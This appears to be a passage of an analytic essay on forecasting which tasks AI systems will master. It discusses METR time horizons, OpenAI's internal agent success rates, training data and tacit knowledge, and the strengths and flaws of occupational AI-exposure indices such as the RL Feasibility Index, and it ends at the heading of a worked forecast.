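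Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this by rating most of their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, whether it limited the agent's resources and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no sign that progress on the messier ones had levelled off.

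If this holds for ordinary work, messiness delays mastery but doesn't prevent it, and forecasters can allow for it by adding some months to their estimates. The evidence is limited, because even the messier tasks in METR's suite had automatic scoring and clear instructions.

METR's November 2026 evaluations also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument presumably takes far less than a week, so a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee success at much shorter tasks that depend on judgement.

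### Real work at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. This is better evidence about messy work than benchmarks are, although it comes from firms that sell the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

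METR's formula can turn these rates into approximate horizons. If the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range, the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew. OpenAI didn't publish these horizons, and the 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in either group, so they could easily be wrong. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October. He finds that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest. He puts Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes.

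If he is right, agents' ability to occasionally finish long tasks is improving much faster than their reliability on short ones. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's tests. METR expects all horizons to grow at a similar rate, which would then be too optimistic for anyone who needs reliable work.

Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong, because the 80% horizon that people extrapolate from benchmarks is 33 times the one at OpenAI. Part of that gap comes from timing different people. METR's times are for newcomers, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, that could account for most of the difference, leaving a factor of about three for messiness and other causes.

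The rise in success rates may also overstate the agents' progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. People who work with an agent every day learn which tasks it does well, and if they delegate more of those, its success rate goes up even if the model stays the same.

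The kind of work made a larger difference than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. In October, the difference between the two length groups was only 11 percentage points. The kinds of task probably differ in length as well, so the two effects overlap, but the kind of task is still a better guide than its length to whether an agent could do a particular job at OpenAI.

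## Training data, tacit knowledge and developers' priorities

OpenAI's agents succeed much more often at some kinds of task than at others, perhaps partly because people have recorded more of how those tasks are done. AI systems tend to do well first at what is common in their training data. The web has millions of Python programs but hardly any records of how a union negotiator decides when to walk out.

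This rule still matters when much of training is reinforcement learning (RL), because RL needs some successful attempts to start from, and pretraining makes those possible. Suppose a model solves 1% of some hard problems in Python, and 0.01% in a programming language one bank invented for its own use. Tests can check code equally well in both languages. But with 16 attempts per problem, training in Python produces both successes and failures to compare nearly 100 times as often.

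*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) tested a version of this on chains of calculation, with a reward that depended only on the final answer and its format. Models learned to reason through the steps when the training included simple examples, but not otherwise. Easy problems help in the same way as abundant data, by providing early successes.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that models still rely on pretraining after reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers had a model without RL training write solutions to competition problems, but at a few points they replaced its choice of word with the RL-trained model's. This improved accuracy. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, far more often than the model without RL training used it, did not bring the same benefit. On this evidence, RL mainly changed a few decisions at the right moments, and the model could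 already write most of each solution.

### Common and rare versions of a task

The best-known evidence for the rule is *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 study by the linguist Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher, using a procedure that is the same whatever the message says. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

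In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained by RL to reason step by step. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But it had much less trouble than earlier models with rare versions of a task. Earlier models were far better at making acronyms from first letters than from second letters, whereas o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

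But o1 generated far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter acronyms, and the difference in accuracy returned on harder tests. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. A model may therefore seem to have mastered a rare task if it is tested only on easy examples.

Newer models show a related effect on mathematics problems that have long been public. *VeRA* (2026) gave 16 models fresh variants of problems from several benchmarks. Accuracy clearly fell only for the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose problems circulate widely online. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, the models scored 12.8 points lower on them than on the originals for the 2024 contest and 6.9 points lower for the 2025 one. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, the drops were 15.1 and 6.3 points. The variants may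 have been somewhat harder than the originals, but the larger drop for the older contest suggests that the models were familiar with its problems. A forecaster who relies on the public problems will overestimate how well the models do on similar new ones.

None of these comparisons proves that frequency itself is the cause, because rare tasks may also be harder. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers controlled the frequency by adding examples of artificial tasks, such as modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), to the pretraining data of OLMo models at set rates. They then tested the models on new examples. Larger models learned tasks that appeared less often. So the amount of data needed to learn a task falls as models grow, and a forecast that a task is too rare to learn may become outdated even if no one records more examples of it.

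Forecasters can't easily check how common a task is in the training data of commercial models. According to *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), only OLMo and the older Pythia family had pretraining data that were fully open and indexed for searching. For other models, the amount of material about the task on the public web is a rough substitute, but it leaves out whatever the developer bought, generated or paid experts to write.

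### Polanyi's paradox

People do some kinds of work constantly without producing any text that explains how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the knowledge behind such work tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver, for example, can't fully state the rules for getting through heavy traffic. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had taken over work with explicit rules, such as routine clerical jobs, but had struggled with work that needs judgement or adaptability.

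The paradox, like Minsky's point about the skills people are least aware of, applies less to systems that learn from examples. Strong Go players can't fully explain their moves, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of past games and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016.

A forecast therefore depends on whether tacit knowledge leaves a trace that somebody can record. For example, an insurance clerk might look at a claim, feel uneasy and telephone the claimant. If the unease came from something in the file, such as a garage invoice dated on a public holiday, a model could learn the pattern from thousands of recorded screens, even if no clerk ever mentioned it. If it came from the claimant's voice in an earlier call, no number of screen recordings would reveal it. Similarly, the videos that robots learn from do not record forces.

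Recordings also contain the clerks' mistakes. If clerks wrongly distrust claims from one part of town, a model that imitates them will do so too. Practice could correct this, because the model would learn from which claims turn out to be fraudulent rather than from what the clerks believed. But to find the frauds the clerks had missed, the insurer would have to investigate some claims that nobody suspected.

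Other knowledge could be written down but often isn't. A scientist could explain why they abandoned an experiment, but journals mostly publish the experiments that worked. This may partly explain why the AI research agents described earlier were much better at running experiments than at deciding when to start again. Scientists could fill this gap by keeping better notes, without having to solve Polanyi's paradox.

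### Recording and simulating office work

At least one company has apparently begun to collect the missing data. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a news report that Meta has started capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents that do office work on their own. It also cites a 2025 report that OpenAI expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", in which AI systems train on recordings of professionals' daily work.

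Recordings like Meta's capture steps that finished documents leave out, such as which file somebody opened first and what they deleted. They are most useful for work that people repeat often. If a company records 1,000 accountants for a year, it gets a huge number of examples of entering an invoice, but at most 4,000 of closing the books for a quarter. It may get only two or three examples of an accountant discovering that a subsidiary has been falsifying its sales figures.

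Start-ups are building simulated workplaces, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe as virtual machines with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser. An agent can practise there thousands of times without affecting real customers, and the software can restore the inbox after each attempt. But the builders still have to decide how to score the work, and they have to invent the colleagues who send the emails. If real colleagues tend to ask for "a quick look" when they mean a full review, an agent will learn this in the simulation only if a builder knew about it and included it.

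Recordings can raise an agent's pass rate enough for practice to work, and a simulated workplace can then provide that practice. Neither of these reports covers how well the resulting agents perform, so they are evidence only of where companies expect progress.

### When an early lead grows

Once an AI system is good enough to use, its use can generate more data. Driverless cars already work this way, since every trip adds to the record. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, three economists at MIT, built a mathematical model of this loop. In the simplest version, each task has its own data, and the productivity of machines at task *i* is:

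productivity = *f*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ^η

*D*ᵢ is the amount of data about the task, and *f*ᵢ is how useful those data are. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so additional data help less and less. At η = 0.2, the value in the paper's numerical examples, doubling the data makes machines about 15% more productive, and it takes roughly 1,000 times as much data to make them four times as productive. Each unit of work adds to *D*ᵢ, whether a person or a machine does it, so people doing a job produce data that help machines replace them.

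Whether a small early lead grows depends on how easily the economy can replace one task with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The economy shifts its machines towards the more productive task if σ is above 1, and towards the less productive one if it is below 1. For two tasks that machines already do, with equally useful data, the model implies:

new data on task 1 ÷ new data on task 2 = (*D*₁ ÷ *D*₂)^(σ × η)

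Suppose task 1 starts with twice as much data as task 2, and η is 0.2. If σ is 0.5, task 1 generates only 1.07 times as much new data as task 2, so its two-to-one lead shrinks. If σ is 5.5, it generates 2.14 times as much, and the lead grows. The threshold is σ = 1/η, which is 5 here. When σ is above the threshold and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, machines concentrate on a few data-rich tasks and never take over the rest.

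A σ above 5 is a demanding condition. It might hold for two styles of advertising, because a business can easily buy more of one and less of the other. It doesn't hold for drafting a contract and negotiating it, because extra drafting can't replace negotiation. In such cases the economy still needs plenty of the lagging task, and doing it produces the data that allow machines to catch up. The value of η matters just as much, and the economists chose 0.2 as an illustration rather than measuring it for a real task.

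Leads can also matter when data on one task help with another. If these links connect every task to every other, directly or through intermediate tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks at any value of σ. Before that, machines can become much better at a "core" of closely linked tasks than at weakly linked ones, because data on each core task improve performance on the others. Mathematics and programming could be such a core, although the experiments on transfer found effects on other subjects ranging from large gains to small losses.

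The model assumes that work automatically produces usable data and that data never go out of date, but a forecaster needs to consider exceptions to both. Tacit work produces usable data only if someone records it, and last year's tax returns can mislead a system about this year's rules.

Farboodi and colleagues allow for a "cold start", in which machines can't do a task at all until they have some minimum amount of data. At η = 0.2, halving the usefulness of the data raises this minimum 32-fold. AI companies try to reach it by hiring lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce examples. This hiring is a useful early sign for forecasters because it happens before the system performs well.

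### What developers choose to train

Developers choose which subjects to hire experts in. Their priorities are the main alternative to verifiability as an explanation for the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, since both have received a great deal of money and attention.

In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an edited transcript of a talk to company founders, Karpathy (2026) revises his earlier rule in this direction. He now attributes the uneven abilities of AI models to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He says many tasks could be scored automatically and reliably, but labs probably left them out of training because they were not worth enough money.

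Karpathy's best example is chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, which some people took as a sign of general progress. Karpathy believes the main reason was that OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to pretraining. Chess was just as easy to check before the improvement, so verifiability can't explain it. For a long time models also miscounted the letters in "strawberry", even though a one-line program can check the answer. Karpathy says developers have since patched this. The early failures probably also occurred because models read tokens rather than single letters.

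The summary that accompanies the transcript reduces the idea to a rough formula, in which a spike in capability depends on verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. An AI model wrote the summary, and Karpathy posted it after reading it through. Multiplying the factors is reasonable, because performance on a task with no data or no attention won't improve much however easy the task is to check. But the factors overlap. Economic value presumably matters mostly because it attracts developers' attention, and attention helps partly because developers then pay for data.

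There seems to be no public breakdown of developers' spending on RL environments by subject, so forecasters have to infer developers' priorities from indirect signs, such as which benchmarks a company reports when it launches a model. Reported benchmarks are a poor measure of effort because companies also tend to report the ones on which their models do well.

### Separating the explanations

The most informative tasks are those that are easy to check but get little training, and those that are hard to check but get a lot.

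| | Much training effort | Little training effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Contest mathematics, common kinds of programming | Counting letters before the patch, programming in a company's private language |
| **Hard to check** | Medical advice, professional documents | Elegant code |

The letter-counting failures suggest that verifiability isn't enough by itself, since models would otherwise do well at both tasks in the top right cell. Medical advice may also be improving more slowly than mathematics, which would suggest that effort isn't enough either. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was much smaller on OpenAI's medical benchmark than on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much effort went into each, and points on the two tests are not equivalent. Professional documents are better evidence that effort matters, because models' results on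 GDPval rose very quickly in 2025 and 2026 even though no program can score the work.

Elegant code is a revealing case because developers already give coding enormous attention. Karpathy complains that agents write bloated, brittle programs, and that he could not get a model to keep simplifying a small program for training language models. He suspects that training doesn't reward good style, or doesn't reward it well enough, and sees no fundamental reason why developers couldn't add such a reward. Style would be easy to score in part, since a computer can count lines and check that the shorter program still passes its tests. If style stayed poor after developers did this, that would be evidence that judging quality is the real obstacle, whereas quick improvement would suggest that developers had neglected style.

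Even with perfect spending figures, comparing only subjects with equal budgets would hide part of verifiability's influence, since developers spend money on a subject partly because its answers can be verified. Whether AI systems improve at mathematics because it is verifiable or because verifiability attracts money hardly matters for predicting the next year or two, but it does matter when priorities change. A company that decides to spend heavily on legal advice will get much further if progress depends mainly on effort than if the lack of a reliable score holds it back.

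An experiment could settle more than further observation of commercial models. Researchers would choose several tasks that developers have ignored, some easy to check and some hard, on which an open model starts with similar pass rates. They would train the model on each task with the same budget and the best available scoring method, then have experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Similar starting pass rates would limit the influence of pretraining data, and equal budgets would remove the influence of developers' priorities. The calculation experiments in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* cover a small part of this design. They included an ordinary language model that had not been trained on the task, and it learned to reason through practice when simple examples were included. The same test is still needed on a task that only an expert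 can mark.

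## Combining the signs: occupational indices and a worked forecast

Until someone runs that experiment, forecasters have to combine the heuristics without knowing how much each one matters. Economists already do this for whole labour markets with exposure indices, which score each occupation by how far AI could do its tasks or speed them up.

### How an index scores a list of tasks

Indices for the United States usually start from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 30.0 lists 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations. Researchers write a scoring rubric, people or language models apply it to every task, and each occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores.

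The standard reference is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Their raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 if neither would be enough. The study's main measure, β, is the average of these scores. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, has a β of 0.5. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks, so β has two versions.

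*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that β describes what a language model of early 2023 could feasibly do, and that people who reuse the scores often forget this. β also doesn't measure mastery, because if a model halves the time a lawyer spends on a contract, the lawyer still has to spend the other half.

Two newer indices are meant to forecast further ahead by scoring the properties that should make a task learnable. Jacob Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (October 2025) turns Erdil's account of Moravec's paradox into four scores from 0 to 2. A task scores high if trained professionals differ widely in how well they do it, if many digital examples exist, if it needs little tacit knowledge, and if the human brain has no special advantage at it. Three language models rated the tasks, and the index averages the four scores with equal weights.

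The RL Feasibility Index, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink first released in May 2026 and have since revised, rates how feasible tasks are for reinforcement learning (RL). It first gives a 0 to every task that requires a body, which is 43.9% of tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then scores each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average score |
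|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Software can cheaply reproduce the setting | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like another | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals come often and concern specific steps | 5.9 |
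| Tool access | The system can work through text or code, without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The task leaves a finished product that someone can grade | 6.6 |

The index for a task is:

RL index = (mean score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

Scores range from 0, for a task rated 1 on every dimension, to 100, for a task rated 10 on every dimension. The model's ratings also depend on the occupation. "Prepare reports" scores high for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh qualitative evidence and other people's views.

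Dishwashers and stonemasons are among the 47 occupations that score exactly zero. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left robotics out of scope, so a zero means only that the index doesn't cover the task, not that machines can't learn it.

### Where the rankings differ

Clerical work is at the top of the RL index. Data entry keyers score 76.08, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Schaal's highest-scoring occupations include online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts. The last two score between 44 and 54 on the RL index, well above its median of 28.9 but far below the clerks.

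The indices differ more sharply over managers. Management is one of Schaal's three most exposed categories, along with the sciences and the group that covers technology, engineering and mathematics. On the RL index, exposure peaks at 42.9 in mid-level jobs and falls to 34.2 for executives, the lowest of any level. Chief executives score below the median occupation on the RL index but above it on β.

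The rubrics explain most of this. Schaal's gives higher scores to work in which the best people far outdo the average, such as management. The RL rubric gives lower scores to work whose results people can't agree on or whose setting software can't reproduce. The evolutionary and iteration-speed arguments conflict over business strategy in the same way. Neither index provides new evidence about which is right, because each index's scores are based on the rule in question.

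The same caution applies to Schaal's finding that his ranking closely matches the order Erdil predicted. He based his rubric on Erdil's essay, so a match mainly shows that the rating models followed the rubric. His prompt even uses debugging software as its example of a task with abundant data.

The RL index also gives high scores to some occupations that β rates low, such as power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers. These workers write little, so a chatbot saves them little time, but their instruments show results immediately and a simulator can imitate many of their decisions. This group accounts for about 3.1 million positions in a large set of American career profiles. Its high scores are the index's most distinctive predictions and would make a good test of the index.

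### Why the indices seem to agree

Despite these differences, the RL index has a correlation of 0.912 with the GPT-4 version of β across all 894 occupations. This is weaker confirmation from a separate method than it looks, because the correlation falls to 0.379 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out the physical tasks. With the human-rated version of β, it falls from 0.854 to −0.102.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two indices give zero to all physical tasks and disagree completely about the rest.

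| Occupation | Share of non-physical work | Index A, non-physical tasks | Index B, non-physical tasks | Index A, all tasks | Index B, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 10% | 40 | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| Bricklayer | 10% | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Payroll clerk | 100% | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Editor | 100% | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The correlation is −1 on the non-physical tasks. It rises to 0.82 on all tasks because both indices separate builders from office workers. So 0.912 mostly reflects a shared assumption that software can't do manual work. The lower figures are the relevant ones for someone choosing between careers as an editor and a payroll clerk.

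In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai makes a similar criticism of β itself. He argues that it largely relabels the cognitive content of jobs, which economists could already measure, and captures nothing specific to AI. Two indices that both track how much of a job is desk work will agree even if neither shows which desk work AI will master.

The low correlations also need careful interpretation. A third measure, γ, gives full credit to tasks that need extra software, and its correlation with the RL index falls from 0.888 to 0.005. But 294 of the 847 occupations that still have tasks after the screen reach the maximum γ, which leaves little variation for any correlation to capture. The strictest measure, α, counts only what a chatbot can do alone, and its correlation hardly changes, from 0.576 to 0.549.

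The difference between the GPT-4 and human versions of β is harder to interpret. GPT-4 and Gemini may share rating tendencies that people don't have, or the human ratings may be less consistent. The two versions differ a lot for some occupations, such as medical transcriptionists, which GPT-4 rates at 0.87 and the human raters at 0.23.

### How much depends on the rating model

Different language models also give different exposure scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply Eloundou's rubric to the same tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, and some pairs of models gave the same label to only 57% of tasks. When the researchers used the scores to study employment by county, one model's scores implied that exposure significantly reduced employment, while another's implied a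 small positive effect that could have been chance. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, and that the models' rankings of occupations barely correlate.

Other rubrics give steadier rankings. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 44 kinds of work activity in 25 groups of British occupations. The rankings from any two models correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude from such an index that writers are more exposed than roofers, but not that a third of jobs are highly exposed.

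These studies may differ partly because they asked for ratings in different forms. Eloundou's rubric requires a single label, while Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each level of exposure. When they tried Eloundou's rubric with one of their models, the agreement between its ratings and the same model's usual ratings was only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

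For the RL index, the occupation scores from three models correlate at 0.965 to 0.971. Agreement on physical work probably inflates these figures too, since the models classified about 94% of tasks the same way at the physical screen. Agreement also can't reveal errors that all the models share. If they were all trained on the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, they may all repeat the articles' errors.

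### Checks against actual use

People in highly rated jobs do use AI more, which is the best available check on the ratings. Henseke and colleagues compared their index with a British survey of workers. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the predicted share of workers using AI software rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth, it stayed below 10%. About a third of the association between exposure and AI use disappeared once they accounted for workers' use of other digital tools. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) also found that exposure strongly predicted AI use among European workers, including when exposure was measured with Eloundou's human ratings.

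Records of conversations with chatbots are a weaker check. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that a platform's records partly reflect who its customers are. In their study, data from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave estimates of employment effects in opposite directions. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns about scores that combine conversation records with theoretical exposure. These scores can't independently confirm the theory because they are partly based on it.

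Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared the RL index with actual adoption, which they call a natural next step. But a high rate of use today wouldn't show that an index can predict which tasks AI will learn later, because people can use AI for tasks it hasn't mastered. A proper test would be to take the scores for tasks that AI systems fail today and check in three years whether they mastered the high-scoring ones first. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* concludes that until evidence of this kind exists, nobody can know whether the estimates are correct.

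### The problem with averaging

The RL index averages its eight dimensions, so a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. Suppose a task gets 1 for verification, because even experts disagree about the result, and 9 for everything else. Its mean score is (1 + 7 × 9) ÷ 8 = 8, so its index is:

(8 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100 = 77.8

This is higher than the 76.08 for data entry keyers, the top-ranked occupation. The comparison is slightly unfair, because an occupation's average includes its less suitable tasks, and a real task would rarely have such lopsided scores. Still, a task that nobody can score shouldn't be near the top of a list of tasks suited to RL.

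Counselling looks like a similar real case. The outcome of psychotherapy is the rubric's example of contested judgement, at the bottom of the verification scale. Yet mental health counsellors, family therapists and substance abuse counsellors all score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. This is partly because physical tasks pull the median down, but the averaging also raises the counsellors' scores.

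Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no better suited to RL than one with the opposite problem. That argument supports treating the two conditions alike, but not averaging them. If lacking either one prevents training, a better rule is to score each task by its weakest condition. Their physical screen already works this way, since high scores elsewhere can't make up for failing it.

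The table applies both rules to four invented tasks. The weakest-condition rule uses the lowest of the eight scores in the formula instead of the mean.

| Scores | Average rule | Weakest-condition rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for verification, 9 for the rest | 77.8 | 0 |
| 6 for everything | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 3 for decision depth, 9 for the rest | 80.6 | 22.2 |
| 3 for everything | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The weakest-condition rule handles the unscorable task sensibly, but it has its own faults. It gives the last two tasks the same score, although one has a single difficulty and the other has eight. The result also depends on one rating, so a single mistake by the rating model can give a task a low score. And the rule treats all low scores as equally serious, whereas Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe a long chain of decisions as an obstacle that training can overcome.

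A reasonable compromise is to use the weakest-condition rule only for conditions that can stop training. For RL, these are a usable score, a setting that allows repeated attempts, and a starting pass rate above zero. The index has no dimension for the pass rate because its rubric assumes a capable pretrained model. The other conditions mostly affect how long training takes and what it costs, so averaging them does less harm.

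Even then, the result applies only to RL, and systems also learn from data and through transfer. AI became persuasive, for example, though no one in those experiments trained it on changes of opinion. A forecaster should find the weakest condition on each route to a skill, then judge the task by its most promising route.

### Eight scores, about two signs

The eight dimensions mostly rise and fall together, so a task that scores well on all of them does not have eight independent points in its favour. In a principal component analysis, which identifies the combinations of scores that account for the most variation, the first combination draws on all eight dimensions and explains 69.0% of the variation between non-physical tasks. The second explains 13.2% and consists almost entirely of tool access.

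A common formula estimates how many independent dimensions a set of scores amounts to. It uses the eigenvalue λ of each component, which measures how much variation that component explains:

(sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²) = 8² ÷ 32.1 ≈ 2

The number of independent signs makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose the odds that AI masters a task soon are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, and that each favourable sign doubles the odds. Eight independent signs would raise the probability to 96%, but two would raise it only to 29%.

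The dimensions may be correlated because the underlying properties are. A task that a program can check, for example, usually gives fast feedback as well. But one model gives all eight scores in a single response, so a general assessment of the task may also affect every score. In either case, a forecaster who has counted verifiability in a task's favour should add little for quick feedback or easy simulation. The heuristics also overlap outside the index. For example, long tasks are slow to practise, and tacit work leaves little data.

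Schaal's four scores have the opposite problem, because the tacit knowledge score tends to fall when the others rise. Work with large gaps between people often takes years of experience to learn, so it may score 2 for variation and 0 for tacit knowledge, while routine data entry scores 0 for variation and 2 for tacit knowledge. If their other scores are equal, the two tasks get the same average for opposite reasons.

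### A procedure for one task

An index ranks hundreds of occupations at once and gives no dates. Someone who cares about a particular task can do better by examining it directly:

1. Define the task, including the conditions, the required success rate, the price and who judges the result.
2. Run current systems on a sample of examples. If they succeed some of the time, find out how older systems did and extrapolate.
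3. If they almost never succeed, apply the heuristics, and consider separately whether a system could learn the task from data, by practice or through transfer.
4. On each route, find the condition most likely to block progress, then judge the task by the route with the best prospects.
5. Give a probability and a date.
6. Write down which results would raise or lower the probability.

The choice between extrapolation and heuristics follows Erdil (2025), who argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence. For tasks they can't do, or do only very badly, he prefers to reason from first principles about computation, data, the cost of feedback and what the human brain achieves. Scores on AI benchmarks often stay near zero for a while and then rise quickly, whereas a trend line through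 the near-zero scores would put success decades away.

Erdil's example of extrapolation going wrong is a forecast based on an exposure index. The economist Daron Acemoglu started with an estimate, based on Eloundou's scores, that language models could affect about 20% of American work by wages. He multiplied it by 23%, the share of exposed tasks worth automating according to a study of computer vision, which left 4.6% of tasks. Assuming modest savings on each, he concluded that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable if the technology amounts to slightly better language models. But Acemoglu assumes that the set of exposed tasks will hardly grow in a decade. If that set doubled, his estimate would roughly double too.

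Forecasts from first principles depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Erdil estimates the chance that researchers will find learning algorithms as good as the brain's by 2030. He supposes that the search will take between 10³⁰ operations, roughly the most that could already have been used on AI, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He treats each tenfold step in between as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 steps, giving a 20% chance, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation. The calculation makes its assumptions explicit, but a different starting point or distribution would change the answer a lot. It also covers human-level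 AI in general, so forecasters can't use it to rank tasks.

Erdil ranks them using his explanation of Moravec's paradox, which implies that AI will master scientific reasoning early. However, Eloundou's study associated scientific skills with low exposure.

Extrapolation also requires a choice of scale. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. A straight line through those percentages passes 100% after another 16 months, which is impossible. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the success rate rose by 1.05. At the same pace, it would reach 80% after another 10 months and 99% after about 32. Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, but this scale at least reflects how hard the last few percent usually are to gain.

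### Three worked forecasts

The three tasks below are proving a stated theorem in a proof checker, drafting a brief for a contested legal case, and loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. The probabilities illustrate the procedure and rest on judgement, so another forecaster could follow the same steps and reach different numbers.

The heuristics disagree about each task.

| Heuristic | Theorem | Legal brief | Dishwasher |
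|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age of the skill | Early | Early | Late |
| Automatic scoring | Early | Late | Fairly early, because a camera can check most of the result |
| Speed of practice | Early | Drafts are quick, verdicts are slow | Late |
| Time a skilled person needs | Late, often weeks or months | Late, often several days | Early, about ten minutes |
| Existing data | Mixed, with a small library of formal proofs but endless practice problems | Early, since courts publish many briefs | Late, though companies are filming housework |

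The RL index would give the dishwasher 0 because of the physical screen. The other two tasks need invented scores. Suppose the theorem gets 10 for verification, simulability, observability, tool access and tangibility, 7 for feedback, 4 for variability and 3 for decision depth. The mean is 8, so its index is 77.8, the same as the unscorable task earlier. The brief might get 9 for tool access and tangibility, 5 for observability, 4 for simulability and decision depth, and 3 for the rest, which gives an index of 44.4. The average puts the theorem well ahead. The weakest-condition rule, applied to all eight dimensions, gives both tasks 22.2, because the theorem's long chain of decisions lowers its index as much as the lack of a reliable score lowers the brief's.

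#### Proving a stated theorem

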